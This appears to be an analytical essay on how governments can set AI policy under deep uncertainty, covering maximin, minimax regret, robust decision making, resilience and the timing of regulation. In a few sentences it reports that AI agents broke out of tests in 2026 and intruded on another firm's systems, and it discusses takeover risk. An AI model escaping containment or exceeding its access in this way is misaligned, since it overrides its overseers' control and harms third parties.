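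Some economists objected that only an infinitely cautious person would follow maximin, since she would turn down a fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases where the odds are unknown, and in this example they are known. He thinks the condition about gains is a more serious problem, because real precautions usually give up something that people care about. A government that eliminated every worst case from AI would also lose large benefits to health and income.

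Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much the cautious option gives up. Suppose one option could turn out at 10 or −5 and another at 15 or −6. Maximin picks the first. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the difference between −5 and −6 matters, which could be trivial or a matter of life and death, and on how much the difference between 10 and 15 is worth. People can often answer these questions without probabilities if they know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

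In the government's table, his questions favour restrictions over working only on present harms, but not over preparing. Compared with working only on present harms, restricting cuts the worst loss from 100 to 30 and raises the loss by 25 if AI never arrives, which looks like a good trade. Compared with preparing, it cuts the worst loss only from 40 to 30 and raises the loss by 18 if AI never arrives. That looks like a poor trade unless the ten points between 30 and 40 stand for something like a million deaths.

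Applying maximin to one hazard after another can also exhaust a government's resources. Suppose a government faces twenty possible catastrophes with unknown odds and twenty other dangers that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of which have a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it spent whatever it took to rule out the first catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the other 39 problems.

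Sunstein suggests a milder rule, based on experiments about fairness. When researchers asked people how a society should distribute its goods, most chose the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could similarly reject any policy with a possible loss above a set limit, say 50, though someone would have to justify that limit. A limit of 50 would rule out working only on present harms, and the government could then compare the other two policies on their results across all three futures.

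### The precautionary principle

Gardiner uses Rawls's three conditions to make the precautionary principle more precise. In his version, decision-makers should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold and the threat is realistic. This is much narrower than the rough principle Vredenburgh criticised, which applies wherever a policy carries a significant chance of very serious harm.

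Critics say Gardiner's version is trivially narrow, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if it cost almost nothing. Expensive precautions can create new dangers. Strict rules against genetically modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food, and a sudden cut in emissions could raise energy prices and put people out of work. Gardiner considered genetically modified crops a good case for precaution, and other writers suggested nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now look badly out of date.

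Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime case for precaution. If a regulator's own scientists reported that a new technology may well do enormous harm, but couldn't say exactly how likely this was, few people would want the regulator to do nothing until they had a precise figure. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without one. Tokson concludes that policymakers should use maximin for AI and prefer meaningful regulation to waiting, although he accepts that the benefits lost could outweigh the harms avoided.

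He is right that uncertainty alone doesn't justify inaction. But he relies on a claim that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent did, depending on the question.

Tokson also argues that the risk can be estimated to some extent. Forecasters can estimate and multiply the chances that someone builds AI more capable than people, that it turns out to be misaligned, and that it then drives humanity to extinction. Each has some precedent. For the last, he points out that humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. With invented figures of 80, 25 and 10 per cent, the result would be 2 per cent, and halving all three would reduce it to 0.25 per cent. If forecasters can estimate these chances well, the first of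 Rawls's conditions fails and the government should weigh costs against benefits in the usual way. If the estimates are only rough, they may still show that the threat is realistic, which is all that Gardiner's version requires of them.

### Regret and the list of options

Minimax regret gives less weight to disaster than maximin does, because it also counts the benefits that a cautious government gives up. One odd weakness is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which policy ranks first.

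Suppose someone adds a fourth policy to the government's table, a complete ban on advanced AI, with losses of 10, 50 and 60. The ban's largest regret is 55, so the government rejects it under the rule. But adding the ban lowers the best available loss from 20 to 10 if AI arrives within three years. This raises the largest regret from preparing to 30, while the largest regret from restricting stays at 25. The government should now restrict rather than prepare, even though it has learned nothing new about either policy.

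An official who favoured restrictions could exploit this by adding an extreme ban to the list. This would not work with maximin, because the worst figure in each existing row stays the same. Analysts who use minimax regret can guard against it by listing only policies the government could adopt, then removing each losing option in turn to see whether the winner changes. If it does, they should report that with the result.

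### Testing a policy against many futures

Analysts who use robust decision making expect to revise the table, which is fixed under maximin and minimax regret. They look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. RAND uses the method for planning in areas such as water, energy and coastal resilience.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when experts are sure to be surprised. For instance, opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it, even if the policy would also make sense under other forecasts. Lempert recommends that experts use several models instead of one, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with the people involved.

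The benefits agency could do this on a small scale. Its staff first agree on what would count as failure, such as a backlog of more than 1,000 suspicious claims, and list what they can't predict. Then they propose a policy in which two caseworkers each check 50 suspicious claims a week, and the agency hires more caseworkers if these two fall behind. Hiring takes ten weeks.

Next, the staff test the policy in thousands of simulated futures, without having to say how likely each one is. They could do this in a spreadsheet, where each row combines a different number of suspicious claims with, for example, a different rate of sick leave and share of false alarms.

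Analysts then search for what the failures have in common. If we ignore sick leave and false alarms, every suspicious claim above 100 a week joins the backlog for ten weeks, so the policy fails whenever more than 200 arrive each week. When many quantities are uncertain, the pattern is harder to see, so analysts use software to find a short description that covers most of the failures.

Finally, they revise the policy and test it again. If the agency kept a list of retired caseworkers who could start within four weeks, the policy would fail only above 350 suspicious claims a week. Staff who expect 150 claims and staff who expect 300 could agree to keep the list without agreeing on the forecast. Anyone who expects 500 can explain why and propose a stronger policy.

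In an early full-scale application, analysts compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, both together and neither, across 1,611 simulated futures. The tax alone did best where new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination did best elsewhere. The analysts then searched by computer for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none. The result was useful because people with different expectations could see from it when each policy would be the better choice.

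### Minimax regret across 100 climate models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies minimax regret to how fast the world should cut emissions. Economists disagree about future growth, the climate's response and the damage from warming, so the team built 100 models from published parts, including five scenarios of population and growth, two climate models and five estimates of damage. They worked out the best emissions path for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models. A path's regret in a model is how much worse it does than the path designed for that model.

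The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net zero in 2050, earlier than about 80 per cent of the candidates. On that path, warming peaks at 2.2°C on average and at 2.6°C in the worst of the 100 models. Across all paths and models, the peak goes as high as 5°C. When the team gave every model equal probability, the path with the best expected result reached net zero nearly thirty years later.

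They explain the faster cuts by the greater regret that comes from emitting too much carbon. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as much at the maximum. The highest regrets came mainly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. An economist who thought those models were mistaken would leave them out, and might well arrive at slower cuts.

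Puzzlingly, the path with the lowest average regret in their results also reaches net zero in 2050. If regret and welfare are on the same scale, ranking policies by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average welfare, because the best possible result in each model is fixed. In the government's table, for example, each policy's average regret is 15.7 below its average loss. At least part of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from how the team measured regret, or from the equal-probability path not being one of the 100 candidates. The asymmetry they found is good evidence for cutting emissions quickly, but the gap is weaker evidence that aversion to regret makes so large a difference.

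Rennels and colleagues also fix each path at the start, so governments in their models cannot speed up or slow down as evidence arrives. They leave such adjustments to future research.

### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive pathways are a way to plan for such changes. Planners set out several sequences of action, decide what to do first, and work out when they would have to switch from one sequence to another. They try to avoid early steps that would rule out later ones.

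London's flood defences are a working example. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* describes a plan, first published in 2012, with several pathways to the end of the century and a framework for switching between them as climate projections change. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, planners brought forward two deadlines in the first full review. Defences upstream of the Thames Barrier must now be adapted by 2050, 15 years earlier than first planned, and the decision on how to replace the barrier is due by 2040 instead of 2050. Planners kept every replacement option open. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* gives 2070 as the date for having the chosen option in place.

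The planners could revise their dates without writing a new plan, and they did so decades before the deadlines. A government planning for AI would have much less time. The barrier takes thirty years from decision to completion, while AI capabilities have sometimes gone from poor to excellent within a year. Flood planners can also measure the sea level directly, but nobody has an equally good measure of how close AI is to transforming society. A government can still keep its options open. The benefits agency, for example, could sign a software contract that it can leave at short notice and keep enough trained caseworkers to go back to deciding claims by hand.

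*Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) draws on ten years of such plans, but AI policy has no comparable record.

### What people have tried for AI

*Rebooting AI Governance* proposes applying methods for deep uncertainty to AI, partly because AI is bound up with the society that uses it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't depend on one forecast of progress through 2030. It recommends tracking what AI can do, treating different risks differently, attaching conditions to use, building several layers of defence and revising regularly. A benefits agency could adopt most of these recommendations now, but they are a framework and do not come from testing rival policies against each other.

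*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts took part. Girven describes a wider programme of 52 sessions, each based on one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence. Each session lasts two hours and is meant to prepare people for such crises, not to predict them. An exercise like this can reveal that two departments each expect the other to act. But nine scenarios are far fewer than 1,611, and a group that plays a crisis once can't find out how a different policy would have worked in the same circumstances.

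Other RAND researchers recommend policies that resemble robust ones. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open, instead of trying to win a race or slow progress. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy. Both papers reach their conclusions by argument.

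Nobody seems to have published a full application of robust decision making to AI policy, with rival policies, thousands of simulated futures and a search for the conditions in which each policy fails. One obstacle is that analysts need at least a rough model of how policies lead to outcomes. Water planners can model how a reservoir fills, but AI researchers disagree about whether licensing developers would make a disaster less likely. A team could include several models of this, as Rennels and colleagues did for climate damage, and find out which disagreements affect the choice of policy. This would be worth doing even if the results were too rough to rank the policies.

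### The case for resilience

Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm and recover. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They think neither compromise between the rival camps nor probability estimates can settle AI policy, so they look for policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions were wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

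| Group | Examples | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Defences for any future | Early warning, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spreading power and access | Competition, open release of models, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

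They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can support them. They would pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course.

The term "no regret" is slightly too strong, because a measure can help in every future and still cost more than it is worth in some of them. In the government's table, preparing has a regret of 7 if transformative AI never arrives, because some of the money would have done more good elsewhere. That regret is small, but a minister who promises there will be none will have trouble defending the budget after a few years without transformative AI.

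Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience for a moral reason. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licensing system based on a forecast of superintelligence would do that, but paying for better defences would not. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He has a point, since reasonable people dispute the basis of many safety and environmental rules. The principle works better as a reason to demand stronger evidence for a restriction than as a reason to rule it out.

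### Resilience against limits on access

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary action by governments. They say an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harms before anyone has shown that they occur, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. Such an intervention may still be right, but each of these features raises the standard of justification.

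Kapoor and Narayanan expect strict limits on access to AI to be burdensome and to fail anyway. Limits on nuclear weapons have required a treaty, an inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and were enforceable partly because bomb-makers need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Researchers have published the main techniques, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would have to restrict those models too, then perhaps paid access to other models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of limits to say how far they would extend the restrictions.

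Kapoor and Narayanan also give examples of governments going too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about making bombs. The government also restricted the export of encryption software because it thought the software would help criminals. Courts and later officials reversed most of these measures, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These cases show that early fears can lead to bad rules, but Kapoor and Narayanan selected them, so they may not be representative. They also acknowledge that societies have sometimes accepted wider government powers in response to a new technology, as they did after terrorists began to use dynamite.

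Kapoor and Narayanan would instead strengthen whatever an attacker would target. For years, programs that search automatically for software flaws have found far more of them than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them well because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

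Supporters of limits might answer that screening DNA orders also limits access. The disagreement is then partly about whether to control the model or the materials, and a government could do both. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that short-term restrictions might help. A few months' delay would help a lot only if hospitals used it to repair their systems.

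Their second feature also fits misuse better than accidents during development. When a criminal misuses a model, limits on the developer restrict someone who did not commit the crime. When a company's own agents get out of a test and break into another firm's systems, as happened in 2026, the company is directly responsible. Rules on how it contains its tests would then restrict the responsible party, and after several incidents they would be based on past events as well as expected harm.

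Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their proposal, resilience, needs legislators, many agencies and thousands of local bodies to act, and that the US federal government is not good at coordinating this kind of work. Restrictions are tempting because a president can impose one alone. The difficulty of coordination is a serious problem for a policy that is supposed to be robust. A government that carried out only half of the preparations it announced would take on the work and expense of preparing and still face much of the danger of doing nothing.

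### Harms that allow no recovery

Resilience also depends on someone being left to recover, so it can't help after extinction and might not help after a permanent loss of control over AI. Only prevention works for these harms. Resilience measures such as early warning and better containment still have some value because they help with prevention, but a stronger free press would do little against a system that had already escaped control.

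Anyone who takes this objection seriously should revise the figure of 40 for preparing when AI arrives within three years. Preparing is the best choice under minimax regret only while that figure is below 45. Above 45, the largest regret from preparing exceeds 25, and restricting becomes the better choice. An analyst who thought that preparation left even a small chance of an unrecoverable disaster might set the figure at 90. Someone who expected the government to carry out its preparations badly could set it well above 45.

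Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute a different figure. They argue that limits on access make society brittle, because a single leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat them, leaving people who had relied on them with few other defences. If so, the loss from restricting when AI arrives soon might be 50 instead of 20. Preparing would then be the best choice under maximin as well as minimax regret. Much of the disagreement between caution and resilience is therefore about what limits on access would achieve, and changing the decision rule won't settle it.

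### How probabilities come back

Even a rule without probabilities needs a list of possible futures, and people draw up that list partly by judging what is likely. The government's table, for example, omits a future in which an asteroid makes AI policy irrelevant. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic also calls for a rough judgement of probability.

The choice of columns can decide which policy wins. If the analysts drop "within 3 years" as too far-fetched, preparing wins under both maximin and minimax regret. If they drop "never" instead, restricting wins under both. An official who leaves early AI off the list has in effect given it a probability of zero, even if they refused to estimate its chance.

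A related objection is that scenarios help people think but not choose. *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) reports a warning by the researcher Dr Parker that decision-makers may eventually need to know how likely the alternative futures are. Some quantitative versions of these methods do use likelihoods at that stage.

Introducing probabilities late helps because people may need to agree only on a range. Suppose the government's advisers set aside the middle column and disagree only about whether transformative AI will arrive within three years or never. Preparing then has the lowest expected loss if the chance of early arrival is between about 10 and 47 per cent. An adviser who puts that chance at 15 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent can therefore both support preparing without agreeing on the number.

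Advisers outside that range may still accept the policy. Suppose one puts the chance of early arrival at 5 per cent and another at 60.

| Policy | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 29.5 | 24 |
| Prepare and review | 13.4 | 28.8 |
| Present harms only | 9.75 | 62 |

The first adviser would rather work on present harms only, and the second would rather restrict. By their own estimates, preparing is less than 5 points worse for each adviser than their preferred policy. Adopting the other's preferred policy would be about 20 points worse for the first adviser and 38 points worse for the second. Both therefore have good reason to settle on preparing, as long as they accept the losses in the table. If the second adviser thinks preparations would be useless against AI that arrived within three years, he has no reason to agree, and the two should discuss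 whether preparations would work instead of when the AI will arrive.

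## Deciding when to act if timelines are uncertain

### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that has decided to prepare still has to decide when to start. The Collingridge dilemma makes this difficult. A technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is new, and by the time they are obvious, so many people and firms depend on it that it is hard to change. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

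The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service recounts. David Collingridge, who set out the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), doubted that better forecasts would solve it. He recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply.

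### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose preparing for a danger costs 10, being caught unprepared costs 200, and the danger has a 50 per cent chance of ever arriving. If the preparations work, a government that prepares now pays 10 whether or not the danger arrives. It could instead wait a year and know by the end of it whether the danger is coming. Let *h* be the chance that the danger arrives within that year.

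- With probability *h*, the danger arrives first and costs 200.
- With probability 0.5 − *h*, it is still on its way, and the government prepares for 10.
- With probability 0.5, it never comes, and the government spends nothing.

The expected cost of waiting is 200*h* + 10(0.5 − *h*), or 5 + 190*h*. That is less than 10 only if *h* is below about 2.6 per cent.

Timelines determine *h*. If the 50 per cent chance is spread evenly over 30 years, *h* is about 1.7 per cent and waiting costs 8.2, so the government should wait. If it is spread evenly over ten years, *h* is 5 per cent and waiting costs 14.5, so the government should prepare now.

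This calculation overstates the value of waiting, because a year may not be long enough to settle the question. Suppose there is only a one in five chance that it is, and that otherwise the government prepares at the end of the year to be safe. Waiting then saves an average of 1 instead of 5, and is worthwhile only if *h* is below about 0.5 per cent. If the government would learn nothing during the year, it has no reason to wait.

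*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) reaches a similar result with a more general model, which compares the expected cost of wrongly blocking an innovation with that of wrongly allowing it. A regulator should block the innovation if wrongly blocking it has a much lower expected cost, allow it if wrongly blocking it has a much higher one, and wait and monitor in between. But waiting is never best if science cannot distinguish dangerous innovations from safe ones. In the example, needless preparation costs 5 on average and failing to prepare costs an extra 95, so a government that expects to learn nothing should prepare.

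### Early rules that are flawed or permanent

The example so far assumes that preparations work perfectly, but rules written before anyone understands a danger may not. Suppose rules written now would prevent only half the loss, while rules written in a year would prevent all of it. If the government can never change the early rules, the expected cost is 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. If it can replace them after a year for another 10, and does so only if the danger is coming, the expected cost is 15 + 90*h*.

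| Policy | *h* = 1% | *h* = 5% | *h* = 15% | *h* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rules now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 6.9 | 14.5 | 33.5 | 62 |
| Flawed rules now, replaced in a year | 15.9 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 42 |
| Flawed rules now, never changed | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the early rules would be flawed and permanent, the government should adopt them only if *h* is above about 29 per cent. If it could replace them later, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Many arguments about whether it is too early to regulate are therefore partly about how easily legislators could correct a mistake.

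Even sound rules can be a poor choice if nobody can repeal them. Suppose the rules would keep costing firms money even if the danger never came, for a total of 40. Acting now would then cost 30 on average, and waiting would be better for any *h* below about 13 per cent. Legislators could avoid this by adding a clause that ends the rules unless a later vote renews them, but opponents might then let the rules lapse just before they were needed.

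Regulators can also learn from a small trial, often called a sandbox, which limits how long a new system runs and how many people it can affect. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it in a sandbox, and after the test decide whether to release or withdraw it. The benefits agency could run new software on 500 claims while caseworkers decide the same claims by hand. This works because the software's errors stay within the trial, but a sandbox would be much less reassuring for AI agents of the kind that have already broken out of tests.

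### RAND on preparing too little and too much

The example also assumed that being unprepared costs twenty times as much as preparing. People often make a similar assumption about transformative AI, and Sarma and colleagues give the arguments on both sides in their RAND report. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which would be useful anyway.

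Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present harms. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers, and prevent defenders from using AI. Some of these losses are impossible to count because nobody can list the inventions researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from unequal losses could justify almost any amount of spending, since someone can always point to a worse catastrophe.

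Both arguments are sound, but they concern different policies. The first compares a disaster with the price of some testing laboratories, and the second is mainly about restrictions. A ratio of 20 to 1 may be plausible for hiring engineers who can evaluate a model, but applying it to a national licensing system would need a separate argument.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish policies that suit both short and long timelines from policies that suit only one. They recommend technical expertise, testing, tracking of AI's capabilities and forums for international coordination whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements, however, are based on a short timeline, and waiting to see how AI affects workers is based on a long one. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to state which timeline they are assuming so that they can reconsider the policy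 when the evidence changes. They also concede that on the shortest credible timelines much of this preparation would not be finished in time, so governments should begin with what they can do quickly.

### Security, innovation and jobs

The right time to act also depends on the type of policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on what models demonstrably can do before companies release them. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, because an insider could misuse it or a thief could copy it. Officials would need access to unreleased models and staff who can test them. They should also consider whether the model would help an attacker, who may still lack a laboratory. For these policies, the report advises planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

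The report recommends steady support for research, computing infrastructure and training whatever the timeline, because these take years to produce results and stopping and restarting them is wasteful. But this advice depends partly on timelines. If the research makes AI more capable, it could bring the danger closer, so someone who expects transformative AI in three years could reasonably want less of it. Steady support looks neutral in the report because the report takes American leadership in AI as a goal.

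For jobs, governments can respond to effects they observe, such as layoffs, falling wages and changes in productivity. But they can't set up a retraining programme or reform unemployment insurance in a month, so Sarma and colleagues want the systems built beforehand and activated when the effects appear. They acknowledge that this approach assumes the disruption would unfold over several years. If AI took over much office work at once, there might be no comparable jobs to retrain people for.

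The benefits agency could divide its work this way. It would test its checks against each new model without waiting for a forged claim, and keep training caseworkers every year. It could wait for claims to rise before opening new offices for people who have lost their jobs, if it had already found the buildings.

### Spreading effort across early and late scenarios

Governments and charities also have to divide their effort between preparing for transformative AI that comes soon and preparing for it to come much later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people may give early scenarios too little attention, even if those scenarios are unlikely. More people will probably work on the problem as time passes, and each additional person tends to achieve less than the one before. People can also postpone work on late scenarios, but not on early ones.

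Suppose each doubling of the total work removes the same amount of risk. If people will have done 10 years' worth of work by the time AI arrives in an early scenario, and 1,000 years' worth in a late one, an extra year of work now removes about 100 times as much risk in the early scenario. Even if that scenario were ten times less likely, the extra year's expected benefit would still be about ten times as large there.

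In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that research on a specific danger is often better done later, when researchers know more about the form the danger will take. Work that sets a field's direction or recruits and trains people should come early, since later work builds on it. Research that has to proceed in sequence should also start early, because adding people at the end can't make up for lost years. Ord therefore recommended more groundwork over the following decade and more research on specific dangers afterwards. Anyone who now expects transformative AI within two years has little time left for groundwork.

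Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the emphasis on early scenarios. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" is how much good someone's effort would do if a given scenario came true. The note accepts that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI taking over, but later ones leave time for money, staff and knowledge to accumulate. It reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over eight years.

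Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. The note gives each of its two authors' estimates of the chance of a near-best future without a takeover, calculated by multiplying the chances of avoiding other failures such as extreme concentration of power. One author's estimates were 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for 2035, and the other's were 0.044 and 0.068. The first author's figures are four to five times the second's, but both authors rate the 2035 future about 30 to 50 per cent more valuable than the 2027 one. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both authors rate 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence by then.

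The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, and that funders should plan for timelines closer to 2035, because new projects need time to absorb large sums. People trying to improve the world after a successful transition should tentatively plan for later still. The note calls some of its inputs "illegible guesses" and says that the 2027 future might have ranked highest on another day.

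A funder also has to multiply leverage by the probability of each scenario. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she needs about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk reduction in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one to prefer the earlier date. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely, she needs only about 0.6 to 0.8 times as much. Forethought published the note in January 2026, before several forecasters moved their dates earlier, so a reader could accept all its estimates of leverage and now choose differently. The note's strongest point is that a short timeline doesn't by itself show where effort will do the most good.

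### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Some politicians and researchers want governments to have good evidence before they restrict AI. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of advanced models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues more narrowly that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence.

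Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Poor evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels provide information.

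They propose fifteen such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, publishing external risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Microsoft never published a report on the erratic behaviour of its Bing chatbot, so outside researchers could not learn why it happened. Blatant prejudice in a model's answers is easier to measure than subtle associations, which can persist after developers have trained the blatant prejudice away. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting warnings before the tenth, which destroyed it. Companies may even have a reason not to look for problems, since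 lawyers commonly warn employees that a written record of a hazard could help an opponent in court. Casper and colleagues would require companies to keep these records and let courts compare them across developers, to give careful companies an advantage.

They compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's, and note that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument but don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because scientists in 1965 already had extensive data on smokers' deaths, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophe.

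The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues also called for registries, incident reports and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should make such measures compulsory now. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because a government that waits without collecting information may know little more a year later. In the earlier example, raising the chance of learning the answer from one in five to certainty reduces the loss from waiting by 4.

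But they are too quick to call the downside of process rules practically negligible. Filling in a registration form costs little, but hiring an outside team to assess every model may be expensive, particularly for a small developer. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, but a firm with ten employees would still have to pay for it unless the rules exempt it.

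In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly recommend preparing early and restricting late. They want governments to hire experts, gather information and gain flexible legal powers now, but avoid heavy rules until the need is clear. They argue that optimists and pessimists can both support this because the costs fall mainly on taxpayers. But they also propose compulsory testing of models before release, which would take up developers' time as well. They also suggest that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. Sarma and colleagues warn against this kind of unlimited argument.

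### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a government that can introduce a new technology into one sector after another. The technology improves faster than the one it replaces, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the government more confident that none is coming. In the model, the government should adopt the technology in a sector once the extra output that year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

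In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. If none appears for 20 years, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and a disaster would cause damage there each year of between one and five times the sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the government discounts the future at 4 per cent. Applying their rule to these figures gives roughly the following adoption dates.

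| Yearly damage after a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sector's output | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Three times its output | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Five times its output | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Full adoption takes almost 60 years for the faster-improving technology and over 40 for the slower one. The faster-improving technology takes longer because damage grows with capability, so it would do far more harm in a sector that could not abandon it. The benefits from growth are also so large and last so long that a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In sectors where damage would be smaller than output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

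In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies bear only part of the damage a new technology causes, so they adopt it too quickly. They may also start in the wrong sectors, such as social media, where a company can profit from disinformation that harms democracy. A government in the model can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record. Taxing every sector at the same rate slows adoption but can't change which sectors adopt the technology first.

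The dates are much less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the other inputs. They also assume that society learns about the technology at the same rate no matter how little it uses it. If people learn mostly from use, a government should try the technology early in a few sectors.

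A harder problem is that the model treats every year without an incident as evidence that AI is safe. If AI becomes dangerous only at a higher level of capability, a decade of safe use at a lower level shows little about whether it will stay safe, much as nine successful launches showed little about the tenth. The model also covers only the use of AI, but some of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. A government that kept AI out of every benefits office could still face risks from systems being tested in laboratories.

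### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him.

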